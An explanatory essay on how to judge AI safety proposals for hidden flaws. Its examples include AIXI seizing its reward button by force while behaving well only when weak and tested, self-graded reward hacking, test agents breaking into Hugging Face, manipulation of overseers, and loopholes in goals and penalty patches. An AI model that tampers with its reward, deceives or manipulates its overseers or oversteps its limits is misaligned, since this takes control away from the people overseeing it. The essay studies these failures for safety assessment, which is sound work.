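# How to Judge Whether a Proposed AI Design Has Hidden Flaws

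## What is being judged and why it is hard

Assessing an AI design means examining a proposed system on paper to judge whether it would be safe, before anyone builds or trusts it. Engineers do much the same with bridges and aircraft, and cryptographers with new ciphers. AI adds another difficulty because the system itself may be very good at finding whatever its designers overlooked. The standard example is AIXI, a design that is unusually easy to examine because it fits on one line.

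### AIXI and its reward channel

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical account of the most intelligent agent possible. AIXI and its environment take turns. In each cycle AIXI acts, and the environment sends back an observation (a camera image, say) and a number, the reward. AIXI starts out ignorant of what kind of environment it is in. It therefore considers every computer program that could have produced its experience so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action that leads to the highest total reward on average across those programs. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the rule out in full. With its last part shortened to a single weight $w$, it is:

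$$\text{next action} = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \, [r_k + \dots + r_m] \; w(a_1 x_1 \dots a_m x_m)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $x$ is what the environment returns (an observation and a reward $r$), $k$ is the present cycle and $m$ is the last. The weight $w$ measures how plausible a given course of events is. It is the sum of $2^{-\ell}$ over every program that would answer those actions with those observations and rewards, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's contribution. The alternating maxima and sums in front represent planning, in which AIXI chooses the best action, averages over what the environment may return, chooses the best action after that, and so on to the last cycle. No computer can carry out the whole calculation, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the upper bound on one formal measure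 of intelligence, the reward an agent can expect across all computable environments when simpler ones count for more.

For safety the part to look at is the square bracket. It contains the rewards and nothing else.

Hutter expected people to supply those rewards. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), he wrote that humans would be the agent's environment and that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes programmers pressing a button whenever AIXI does something they like. AIXI maximises presses and the programmers press for good work, so AIXI does good work.

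But doing good work is only one way for an agent to get a high number through its reward channel. In *Optimal Agents*, a 2005 talk from his time at the University of Auckland, Nick Hay argued that we don't want agents of this kind, because they do what people care about only if the reward is robustly tied to it. Where the tie is imperfect, they will generally do something else. *AI safety mindset*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, credits Hay with the blunter point that AIXI would get more reward by taking the channel away from its programmers than by pleasing them, even if it had to invent new technology and overpower everyone who might interfere.

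Suppose, using made-up numbers, that AIXI lives for a million cycles and can get a reward between 0 and 1 in each. Honest work earns 0.6 a cycle, or 600,000 in all. Seizing the button takes 10,000 cycles without reward and works nine times in ten. If it works, AIXI gets a reward of 1 in every remaining cycle, and if it fails, AIXI gets nothing. The expected total from seizing the button is then 0.9 × 990,000 = 891,000, so AIXI would seize it. AIXI would choose honest work if the chance of success were below about 61%. It would therefore behave well while it was too weak to succeed that often, which is also when people would be testing it.

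An AIXI that seizes the button is following its description exactly, so this is not a malfunction. A malfunctioning machine departs from its description and can be fixed by making it conform, but a more faithful implementation of AIXI would only seize the button more reliably.

Hutter anticipated part of this in a 2003 paper, where he warned that intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten their human teachers to get more reward. He called this a general problem of successful AI with "nothing specifically to do with AIXI". He was right that the problem is general, but that hardly makes it less worrying. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists the same flaw for reinforcement learning in general (the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward), and gives the example of a board-game program that tampers with the sensor counting its score. Hutter thought AIXI would probably resist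 direct tampering for the same reason most people avoid hard drugs, which is that it is bad for long-term survival, and in 2012 his answer to whether AIXI would tamper was still "Likely no".

In terms of the numbers above, Hutter's argument is that the agent dies soon after the seizure, which would reverse the result of the sum. The argument is weak because an agent that plans over its whole life can secure its survival first and tamper afterwards. Hutter's later papers are much closer to the objection. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) states flatly that reinforcement learners have an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor, a problem known as wireheading. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) reviews the arguments that AIXI would seek arbitrary power, including power over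 people.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne explain in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) why nobody can count on AIXI to learn from experience what the button stands for. A large reward may mean that something in the world satisfied the programmers, or that what counted was the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute the second interpretation, under which the agent gains by tampering with the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares the situation to training a bear cub with fish. The cub behaves, but the training can fail once the animal is a grown grizzly and understands its own strength.

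*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) demonstrates a small version of the problem. In its experiments, a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, summarised texts and graded its own work. When its own grade set the reward, reward rose to nearly 1.0 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. Under outside grading, both were about 0.20. The result confirms that reward can stop reflecting what it is meant to measure once the learner sets it. It is not evidence that a system would take control of its reward, because this model had that control from the start.

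### Terms

A design (or proposal) is a description of an AI system, including its goal and how it chooses actions, that somebody offers as safe. Hutter offered AIXI as a theory of intelligence, and it becomes a design in this sense only when we add people who control its reward with a button.

The specification is the precise statement of what the system should do or maximise, in this case the formula with its sum of rewards. A safety argument is the chain of claims, assumptions and evidence that leads from the specification to the conclusion that the system is safe. A rough safety argument for AIXI would be that AIXI maximises reward, its makers control the reward and give it only for behaviour they approve of, and therefore AIXI behaves as they would like.

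A hidden flaw is a property of a design that would make it unsafe and that its assessors have not noticed. AIXI's hidden flaw is in the claim that its makers control the reward. This is true at first but stops being true once the system can take that control away, and nothing in the specification gives AIXI a reason not to. A critic is any person, team or AI system that looks for flaws. Hay was a critic of AIXI, and so was Hutter, its designer, who came close to identifying the flaw but judged the danger small.

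### Why this is harder than checking a bridge

A bridge builder searches for a design that stands up. In computer security, as Yudkowsky describes it, the task is to find a design against which every attack within the opponents' reach will fail. The builder claims that there is a design $d$ that works, while the security claim is that there is a design $d$ such that, for every attack $a$, $a$ fails against $d$. The "for every" is what makes the security claim hard to establish. An assessor usually receives a finished design, so only this part remains to be checked. A single successful attack is enough to show that the design is flawed, but the question remains open even after a thousand attacks have failed.

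A bridge also has to stand under every load and in every wind, and engineers check for that. But how the wind blows doesn't depend on where the weak rivet is, so a margin over the worst expected load covers nearly everything that will happen, and weaknesses that are rare enough don't matter.

Rare flaws still matter against a directed search, and Yudkowsky uses a calculation to show this in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety. Take a system that accepts one kilobyte of input at a time. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are $2^{8000}$ possible inputs, or about $10^{2400}$. Suppose that $10^{100}$ of them make the system do something its designer didn't intend. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but a random input has only a $10^{100}/10^{2400} = 10^{-2300}$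 chance of being one of them. At a billion random inputs a second, finding one would take $10^{2291}$ seconds on average, and the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old. Neither random testing nor ordinary use will ever find the fault.

Now suppose someone searches for a fault deliberately. To add an example to Yudkowsky's, say the system's response reveals whether each successive byte of a particular bad input is correct. Each of the 1,000 bytes has 256 possible values, so the search needs at most 256,000 tries, which take about a quarter of a millisecond at the same billion inputs a second. Real systems seldom reveal this much, but an attacker who understands the system can often work backwards from the behaviour he wants to an input that produces it. Although the faults are as rare as before, the choice of inputs now depends on where they are.

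The search need not come from an enemy, and MIRI's dialogue puts the weight on optimisation, meaning any process that systematically selects for particular outcomes. AIXI contains such a process in its row of maxima. Of all the sequences of actions open to it, very few end with AIXI in possession of the button, and a machine acting at random would practically never hit on one. The maxima pick out whichever sequence brings the most reward, however rare it is. Anyone who predicts that AIXI will do as its makers like is therefore claiming that every other plan available to it scores lower. People who make the prediction seldom notice that they have claimed anything so large. (Researchers dispute whether a standard that comes from computer security suits AI in general.)

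Assessment is not hopeless, because if a system has no misbehaving states, no search will find one, however clever. But an assessor cannot try all $10^{2400}$ inputs. To rule out misbehaviour on every input, the assessor needs an argument that covers them all at once, so the safety argument needs at least as close an examination as the system's behaviour.

### Five criteria, and a second question

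Assessors judge a design by five criteria. It should be feasible, because otherwise they may approve something that nobody could build, or whose buildable version would differ from the one on paper. It should resist exploitation, so that neither the system's own search nor an outside agent can gain from gaps in it. It should be understandable, because assessors can miss a flaw in plain view if they cannot follow how the design arrives at its actions. It should be simple, because any part or assumption might be the one that fails. Finally, it should be argued rigorously, so that assessors don't accept arguments that sound right but establish nothing, and proponents can't change what they meant once someone has found a hole.

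A design can do well on some of these and badly on others. AIXI's definition is complete and fits on one line. Yudkowsky values AIXI for this, because a critic can direct an objection at the formula and nobody can reply that they meant something else. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) defends formal definitions even of systems that nobody can run, because without a well-defined algorithm "all design and analysis would be hand-waving". Simplicity and rigour made AIXI's flaw easier to state but did not remove it. The formula specifies only what AIXI maximises. An AIXI robot's behaviour also depends on facts about robots, teachers and batteries that are not in the equation, so Hutter could read his own equation correctly and still expect AIXI to leave its reward alone.

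If a critic applies all five criteria and finds nothing wrong, the design may be sound, meaning that it has no flaw that would defeat its safety claim under the stated conditions, or the critic may not have been good enough to see the flaw. Someone who checked only the mathematics of Hutter's 2003 paper would have had no reason to object to AIXI, since the flaw is not in the mathematics. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier has remarked that anyone can invent a security system he himself cannot break. This suggests that an inventor's failure to find a flaw is weak evidence that the design is sound, and the same doubt applies in some degree to every critic. Failed attacks do make it more probable that a design is sound, but how much more depends on how skilled the attackers were.

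An assessor starts by stating the proposal exactly and asking whether anyone could build it, then checks whether it can be exploited, whether it is simple and understandable, and what its proofs cover. Next, the assessor searches for flaws. If the search finds none, the assessor interprets that result by considering how good the critics are and whether a person or an AI system has made the proposal look better than it is. The shutdown button, a scheme for making an AI let its operators switch it off, then serves as a worked example for every step.

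## State the proposal and check that it can be built

AIXI is defined by an equation, but most proposals for safe AI are a few pages of prose. The assessor's first job is therefore to get the author to commit to a definite design.

### What has to be on paper

Suppose a proposed AI research adviser only answers scientists' questions, and people check every answer before anyone uses it. A critic needs more detail to evaluate this proposal properly. The author has to name the task, which might be inventing drugs or tidying up references, and the capability level, such as whether the adviser is better at chemistry than its checkers. The author also has to state the operating conditions, such as how long the checkers get and whether the adviser has internet access, and the assumptions, for instance that checkers can recognise a harmful answer and that nobody goes around them. Finally, the author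 has to explain why safety follows. Here, the argument is that every harmful answer reaches a checker, who recognises it and throws it away, so nobody acts on it.

Yudkowsky has complained that when authors leave the task vague, they can give each critic a reasonable-sounding reply by describing a different machine. Suppose one critic says the adviser would be useless, since people can only check answers they could nearly have worked out themselves. The author pictures a brilliant machine and replies that it would design drugs no chemist could. Another critic says such a machine would be dangerous, because nobody could tell its cures from slow poisons. The author now pictures a modest machine and replies that people check every answer.

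Let $u$ be the lowest capability at which the adviser is useful, and $s$ the highest at which the checkers still catch every harmful answer. The author needs to show that $u \le s$, and then pick a capability between the two. Answering the first critic with a machine above $u$ and the second with a machine below $s$ doesn't show this, because the author could give both answers even if $u > s$, in which case no version of the adviser is both useful and safe.

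This theme came up repeatedly in Yudkowsky's conversations with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in late 2021. It also makes more work for critics. Yudkowsky's 2018 objections to Paul Christiano's approach to AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend) were long partly because he had to follow several versions of it, each of which he thought failed for a different reason.

Naming the task can also help the author. The author may find that the AI can do the job without reasoning much about human minds, a skill Yudkowsky considers especially dangerous for an AI to have, or that the plan needs ten years when its makers would have two. Someone who disagrees with the two-year estimate can then dispute it directly, which is more useful than arguing about whether the plan feels promising.

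An author can decline to name a capability level by claiming that the design is safe at every level. That is a legitimate but much larger claim, and the author then has to defend it for machines far more capable than any that exist.

### Training stories

Modern systems are also hard to specify because nobody writes their behaviour line by line. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs score well, and many different networks would score equally well. Even a full description of the training may therefore not determine which network it produces.

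Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher then at MIRI, proposed a format for closing this gap called a training story. It has two parts. The training goal describes the kind of algorithm the trained network should run and explains why running it would be safe. The training rationale explains why the training would produce that network rather than another. Hubinger divides the rationale into constraints, which any network produced by the training must satisfy, and nudges, which make some of the networks that satisfy the constraints more likely than others.

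The table applies the format to microscope AI, one of the designs Hubinger has assessed. Developers train a network to predict a large body of data, never let it act, and examine its internals to find out what it has learned about the world.

| Part of the story | What the author has to write | Microscope AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training goal: description | What algorithm should the network run? | It predicts data from a model of the world and pursues no aims of its own |
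| Training goal: safety | Why would that be safe? | The network takes no actions; people read its knowledge and decide what to do |
| Training rationale: constraints | What must be true of any network that passes training? | It predicts the training data well |
| Training rationale: nudges | Why this network, among all that pass? | Prediction doesn't call for aims, so a simple predictor probably has none |

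The last row is the weak one, as the word "probably" suggests. Hubinger's stories can include a check on it. In one, reproduced in *Summarize an Alignment Proposal in the form of a Training Story*, the developers use tools for looking inside the model mostly to verify that the nudge was strong enough. They halt the training if the tools show the model starting to optimise for something as an agent would.

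Once the rows are filled in, two people who disagree about microscope AI can see where they disagree. One might accept that a pure predictor is harmless but doubt that training would produce one. Testing the network's predictions won't settle that dispute, because a network with aims could predict just as well.

The proposer should write the training story, if possible. *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories for SERI* (2022) fills in stories for other people's proposals, and warns that those people haven't endorsed them and that its author's understanding of the proposals is fairly shallow. An objection to a story written by someone else may refute only that person's summary and not the proposal.

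### Safety cases

A training story suits a system that doesn't exist yet. For a particular system in a particular use, engineers write a safety case. The British nuclear industry adopted this format in 1965, and aviation, carmaking and other industries use it too. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed one of the early versions for advanced AI and sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy although it could do harm, or (for much more powerful systems) that credible AI advisers vouch for it.

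A safety case commonly consists of claims, argument and evidence. Suppose the claim is that a system, in the form its users will get, can't carry out a new kind of cyberattack, and the evidence is that it failed all fifty attack exercises testers gave it. This evidence supports the claim only if the exercises were no harder than the attacks that matter, the system didn't deliberately underperform, and no user will get better performance from it than the testers did. These three conditions form the argument, and each is itself a claim that needs evidence. If an assessor finds no evidence for one of them, the safety case has a gap.

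In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. They cite one published framework that supports the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel cyberattack" directly with evidence, with no argument connecting the two. They also object that safety cases for the most capable AI systems focus on the moment of release. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the reason to believe it is safe. If a developer only tests a finished model and reports that nothing bad happened, the safety case risks becoming what safety engineers call paper safety, a document that confirms a decision already made.

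Feakins and colleagues give an example that starts from the claim that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under it they list two hazardous events: the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, or it deceives its developers about its aims. For each event they list controls during development, at release and afterwards, with evidence for every control. This is better than a list of test results because an assessor can see which control is supposed to stop which event. The argument still depends on the list of events being complete, and they concede that nobody is yet sure which events belong on it. A well-organized safety case can also be unclear. External reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case found key terms undefined.

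In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. That September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any reinforcement learning run on frontier (the most capable) models continues. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that such cases could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

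OpenAI's guidelines include some checks against safety that exists only on paper. According to Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent, the training team has to answer it, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. A newly discovered flaw that might invalidate the case triggers a plan for pausing the runs that depend on it.

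These rules partly address the complaint about release-day safety cases, since they applied while the model was still in training. However, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they covered only reinforcement learning, not the company's own use of a model or its release to the public. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release.

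OpenAI also agreed that month to let outsiders test some of its claims. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces the four that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, will assess: training did not incentivise subversion, strong evaluations do not elicit it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Claims this short are useful to an assessor because they are easy to challenge. For example, an assessor can ask how strong a "strong" evaluation is. The third claim also relies on the fourth, because if the models could hide the reasoning behind an attempt, a clean record in internal use would be much weaker evidence that they had attempted nothing.

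### Bounded and unbounded designs

Once the proposal is written down, the assessor can ask whether anybody could build it. This question is hardest to answer for an unbounded design, such as AIXI, which is defined as if computing power were unlimited. Nobody will ever run AIXI, so its behaviour matters in practice only if we can learn something from it about machines that people can run.

Chess gives the best reason to think that it might. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how an unlimited computer could play perfectly. It would follow every line of play to the end of the game and then work backwards, choosing at each turn the move with the best guaranteed result. By Shannon's estimate there are around $10^{120}$ games, so no machine can do this. But programmers now knew what to approximate. They wrote programs that looked a few moves ahead and estimated how good the resulting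 position was, for instance by counting the pieces.

Researchers at MIRI, including Nate Soares, defend work on unbounded AI designs, which assume unlimited computing power. They argue that someone who can't say what program they would run on an unlimited computer doesn't yet know what they want to compute, so faster computers won't help. AI safety has this problem, because nobody has written a program that would reliably do what people want, even with unlimited computing power. Unbounded designs also help expose flaws, since a flaw like AIXI's incentive to control its reward button remains when computing power is limited.

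Good results about an unbounded design are harder to carry over to a version that can be built. Early chess programs had a fault that Shannon's perfect player could not have. A program that searched six moves ahead and found that it would lose its queen on the sixth might give up a pawn to delay the loss to the eighth. The loss was then beyond the reach of its search, so it rated the position as better, although it had lost a pawn and was still going to lose the queen. Programmers call this the horizon effect. The approximation introduced the fault, so studying perfect play would not have revealed it.

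A safety argument can fail in the same way. Suppose a proof shows that an unbounded design scores every harmful plan at least $\delta$ below its best harmless plan, and so never picks a harmful one. A real machine only estimates the scores. If no estimate is ever off by more than $\varepsilon$, the machine can prefer a harmful plan only when the two errors together make up the gap, so the proof still protects us as long as

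$$2\varepsilon < \delta.$$

Developers can usually measure a machine's typical error but not its worst one. Suppose a machine's estimate is exact for one harmless plan, and every harmful plan is worth less than that plan by four times the typical error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, each harmful plan has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of looking better than the harmless one. A machine that considers a hundred harmful plans has about a 0.3% chance of choosing one. If it considers a million, about thirty will look better, and it will almost certainly choose one of them. Its estimates are equally accurate in both cases, so the added danger comes only from considering more plans.

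So an author who offers a proof about an unbounded design also needs an argument about the machine that somebody will actually build. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), Joshua Fox and Sotala argued that MIRI (called the Singularity Institute, or SI, until that year) could not supply one. As they understood it, MIRI planned to develop a perfect theory of safe AI and then implement it before anyone else built a general AI. They said the implementation would need heuristics, rules of thumb that work well enough but carry no guarantee, so the theory's proofs would not apply to the machine. They added that the proof might contain a mistake, and that teams that accepted heuristics from the start would build a general AI first.

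They therefore wanted work on imperfect safety measures for imperfect systems, alongside the theory. As an illustration, they said a 10% chance of complete safety is worth less than a 40% chance of a measure that is 40% safe. The expected safety is 10% in the first case and 16% in the second.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the 40% was imaginary. He had seen many ideas that seemed to their inventors to have a 40% chance of working and that he knew to have none. His example was an AI that repeatedly rewrites itself, with some independent chance $p$ each time that its goals come out damaged. After $n$ rewrites the chance that they are still intact is

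$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

Yudkowsky mentioned a billion rewrites. Over that many, even a $p$ of one in a million makes the chance of intact goals $e^{-1000}$, which is effectively zero. Keeping the total risk under 1% would take a $p$ below one in a hundred billion. He argued that somebody content with "probably works" would never do this calculation, and so would never discover that the design was certain to fail. He said he wanted methods without an independent chance of failure at every step, not perfect safety, and thought such methods might exist because computer chips are highly predictable.

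This is a good answer to the 40%, and it shows why an assessor should ask where such figures come from. But it doesn't address the other half of the objection. Even if MIRI had finished its theory, someone would still have had to show that the approximations in the running program didn't reintroduce the failures. Fox and Sotala have also been right about the race so far, since the strongest AI systems are trained neural networks that nobody derived from a theory of safe AI.

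Trying to build something can also expose mistakes in the theory. A cryptography research assistant in the same discussion, who mostly sided with Yudkowsky, recalled a false theorem published in a major peer-reviewed journal. A counterexample was found after a student tried to implement the result for his thesis.

### What safety costs, and whether it lasts

Christiano has remarked that it is easy to avoid building an unsafe AI, because you can build a spreadsheet instead. We should therefore judge a safe design by how much it gives up. He asks for methods that are secure, competitive and scalable, and sets a demanding standard for each.

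A secure method works even under the worst possible conditions. The system may make mistakes, but no input should lead it to try to hurt people, at least while people keep physical control of the hardware. A competitive method produces an AI about as efficient and capable as the best that anyone could build by any means. A scalable method keeps working no matter how powerful the underlying learning becomes.

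Under Christiano's test for competitiveness, the extra resources that safety requires may grow, but they should grow more slowly than the system, so that their share of the total falls towards zero. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, and that the company's new security standards have significantly delayed its research. A company can probably accept 20%. But if the figure stays at 20% for every later model, the method fails Christiano's test, and if the monitors have to grow faster than the models they watch, the figure will rise.

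He cares about this because a developer who takes on a large burden alone may fall behind one who doesn't, leaving the least careful developer with the strongest system. Governments could prevent that by requiring every developer to take on the same burden, so a burdensome design can still be useful. But its safety argument then also assumes that governments will do this, and the author should list that assumption with the others.

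Scalability is the requirement that most proposals fail. Christiano expects it to rule out any hand-written reward, because such a reward only roughly matches what people want, and a capable enough learner will find where the two differ. The arguments of Clymer and colleagues also differ in how well they scale. An argument that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe may be sound today, but it stops being sound when the next model is more capable, and the developer then needs a different argument. That is acceptable as long as the safety case states the level of capability at which the argument stops holding.

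Christiano admits that there may be no method that meets all three requirements. He aims for them anyway because, when the future is uncertain, it is easy to decide that a weaker method will probably be all right. When a design falls short, an assessor can use the requirements to find out which further assumptions it needs, rather than rejecting it automatically.

Hubinger's comparison of eleven proposals uses four criteria that are closer to how developers train neural networks. Two concern safety. Outer alignment is whether the model that best meets the training objective would do what people want, and inner alignment is whether the model that training actually produces would. A proposal can meet one of these criteria without the other because a model may end up pursuing something other than its training objective, as Hubinger discusses in the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on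 Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*. The other two criteria are training competitiveness, which is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals would keep some of that lead if it trained its AI this way, and performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished AI would be good enough compared with the alternatives.

Microscope AI does well on outer alignment. Its objective is to predict data, and a perfect predictor that never acts has few ways to do harm. Most designs do worse, and perhaps all designs fail if outer alignment is taken literally, since the best possible score on almost any objective comes from tampering with the scoring, as AIXI would. Inner alignment is less certain, because it depends on the last row of the table above. If the network did develop aims, it could affect the outside world only through the people studying it, so it would have a reason to influence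 what they found in it.

The design looks reasonable on training competitiveness, since developers already train language models to predict text and the added expense is mainly the tools for looking inside them. It gives up performance for safety. A rival's AI can run a laboratory or a company by itself, while the owners of a microscope AI must extract its knowledge piece by piece and do the work themselves. Scalability is a further problem, because extraction gets harder as networks become more capable. A network that contains more knowledge of chemistry than any chemist has may store it in concepts unfamiliar to chemists, and its owners would have to learn those concepts before they could use them or notice anything wrong with them.

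## Check whether the design can be exploited

Microscope AI has few ways to do harm because it never chooses an action. Most other designs choose actions, usually by searching for whatever scores best on some measure. That search may find a high-scoring outcome nobody wanted. An outside agent, such as a criminal or another AI, may also exploit how the system chooses.

### Look for the highest-scoring outcome

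An assessor can check the system's own search with a simple procedure:

1. Write down exactly what the system maximises.
2. Ignore the outcome its designers have in mind.
3. Look for the outcome with the highest score, however strange it is.
4. If nobody would want that outcome, change the design to rule it out, and start again.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, described a goal that makes a good test case. His agent stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Its reward is the number of bits it saves when it finds one:

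$$r = L_{\text{old}}(h) - L_{\text{new}}(h)$$

Here $h$ is the history of observations and $L$ is the number of bits the agent needs to store $h$, before and after it learns something. An agent that discovered Newton's law of gravity would earn a large reward, because one short rule replaces separate records of many falling objects. An agent earns nothing by sitting in the dark, where its observations are already as compressed as they can be, or by watching white noise, which can't be compressed.

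According to Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, Schmidhuber proposed this in a 2009 talk as the best and most moral goal for an AI, and expected it to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that the AI would score higher on this goal by building a device that encrypts a very regular stream of data and then reveals the key.

Suppose, for illustration, that the device encrypts a million zeros. Without the key, the output looks random, so the AI needs about a million bits to store it. Once the AI has the key, it can store just the key and the instructions for regenerating the output, in perhaps a thousand bits, which earns a reward of about 999,000. The device can start again a moment later with a new key, so the AI can collect this reward repeatedly, whereas it can discover gravity only once. Schmidhuber's design gives no reward for noise or for data that is already predictable,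 but the AI can still earn reward by using the device to turn apparent noise into predictable data.

Arbital describes the general mistake in terms of two lists of options. The designer goes through the options he can think of, finds that $\pi_1$ (doing science, say) scores highest on the goal $U$, and approves of $\pi_1$. The AI searches a longer list, which also contains some $\pi_0$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_0] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_1],$$

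and $\pi_0$ may be worthless or harmful by the designer's own standards.

Designers may miss $\pi_0$ because they stop searching too early. Science improves compression more than sitting in the dark does, but a maximiser will do science only if nothing else improves compression more. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* adds that people rarely think of options they would hate, just as someone trying to open a stuck jar doesn't consider dynamite. These explanations are guesses about psychology, but they suggest giving step 3 to someone who doesn't like the proposal.

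Schmidhuber has kept the idea, and *Position* (2026), which he wrote with Herrmann, defines interestingness as expected future compression progress. Yudkowsky's objection applies to a system that maximises only compression progress. It doesn't refute the definition as an account of what people find interesting.

In 2011, users of the discussion site LessWrong turned the procedure into a game called *The Friendly AI Game*. Some players proposed goals for a superhuman AI, and others explained how an AI with those goals would do something hideous. One player suggested an AI whose only goal was to answer yes-or-no questions correctly. Others replied that it might turn the solar system into computers to settle a hard question, or alter people so that they asked easy questions as fast as possible.

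Another player, Dorikka, proposed that the AI deposit 100 dollars in a bank account and then shut down, a goal modest enough that nothing drastic should be necessary. An opponent answered that even if an ordinary deposit would work 99.9% of the time, the AI might add another 0.099 percentage points by starting a nuclear war to distract anyone who could interfere. The war might destroy the bank five minutes later, but by then the deposit would have counted. A defender replied that hacking several banks would be more reliable than a war. This reply is fair because an objector has to show that the bad outcome scores higher than the harmless ones, and many objections in the thread don't. But the goal is still flawed, because nobody wanted the AI to hack banks either.

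The shutdown clause had a gap too. Before switching itself off, the AI could build a second AI to protect the deposit, and the second AI might take over everything as a precaution. Dorikka answered that the AI should also shut down whatever it controls. Someone pointed out that "shut down anything you have control over" sounded like the kind of event they were trying to avoid.

A player named Alexandros proposed that the AI should do nothing its designer wouldn't approve of, and should submit every plan to a simulated copy of the designer. One critic noticed that the AI would need approval to ask for approval, so Alexandros made asking the only exception. Then cousin_it, another player, said that a plan might contain a sequence of words that would make the copy approve almost anything. Another critic imagined ten thousand small changes to the world, each innocuous, that added up to a catastrophe.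 The AI would have to summarise them for the designer, which would require knowing which details mattered morally, and an AI that knew that wouldn't need a supervisor. Alexandros conceded that he had no valid response.

The opening post warned that failing to break a goal would not prove it safe, and that players might come to think the solution was "a long list of special cases".

### Why patches often fail

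Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives a hypothetical example of such a list. Programmers build an AI to make people happy, and at first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it gets smarter, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it plans to use cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official schedule, so it starts research on a new one. After they forbid it to administer drugs, it plans to pay people to administer them, and then to advertise heroin. Eventually it goes back to taking out the rubbish. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains directly, it is too capable for the programmers to correct.

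Each patch replaces the goal $U_i$ with $U_i - P_i$, where $P_i$ is a penalty for the latest bad outcome. This moves that outcome down the ranking and leaves the order of all the others unchanged, so the system pursues the next-highest one, which is often very similar. For example, a penalty for heroin leaves cocaine, which scores well for the same reason. Testing after each patch can be misleading because the next loophole may need abilities the system doesn't have yet.

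Patches can work in a small enough domain. In noughts and crosses, a rule against playing in the centre keeps a program out of the centre, since we can check all nine squares. Patches can also work where the designers can state exactly what they want, as they can with checkmate. They become unreliable when the designers can't define what they want and the system searches too many possibilities to list.

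MIRI's *AI Alignment*, a talk by Yudkowsky, gives a more technical example. To stop a robot from flooding a workshop while it fills a cauldron, its makers penalize it for its impact on the world. If they count how many things its actions affect, the penalty works until the robot learns about gravity. Every movement then affects every particle its gravity can reach, so all actions get the same penalty. The makers switch to measuring how far each particle ends up from where it would have been if the robot had done nothing. But now a robot that cures cancer has a reason to make sure the patients still die, to keep the death statistics unchanged. And since even small disturbances change the weather completely within a year, the penalty doesn't discourage the robot from rearranging the atmosphere as it likes.

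A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a real case from the early 1980s. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame, and when the organisers changed the rules, it found new strategies close to the ones they had blocked. The post itself asks whether an AI could learn from a few patches what the others would be, and so infer "Don't imprison small children" without anyone writing it down. It leaves open whether such an AI might learn to manipulate whoever supplies the patches.

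Christiano, commenting on Arbital's article, agreed with most of it but drew a different conclusion. He thought maximising a goal minus some improvised penalties looked so hopeless that reasonable researchers would instead look for designs that don't maximise an explicit goal at all. As a rule of thumb for assessors, if the author's last three changes each addressed a particular bad outcome, there is probably a fourth such outcome, and the author should change what the system searches for.

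### How much a flawed score costs

If a system picks the highest-scoring option, that option's true value will usually be lower than its score, even if there is no obvious loophole. Suppose each candidate plan has a true value $V$ and the system has access only to a score $S = V + E$, where $E$ is an error. Let $V$ and $E$ be independent, each with a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1).

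The best of 1,000 draws from a standard normal is about 3.24 on average. The scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the best score averages

$$3.24 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 4.6.$$

Value and error contribute equally to the spread in scores, so on average half of the winning plan's score is error and the plan is worth about 2.3. A system that could measure true values would have found a plan worth 3.24.

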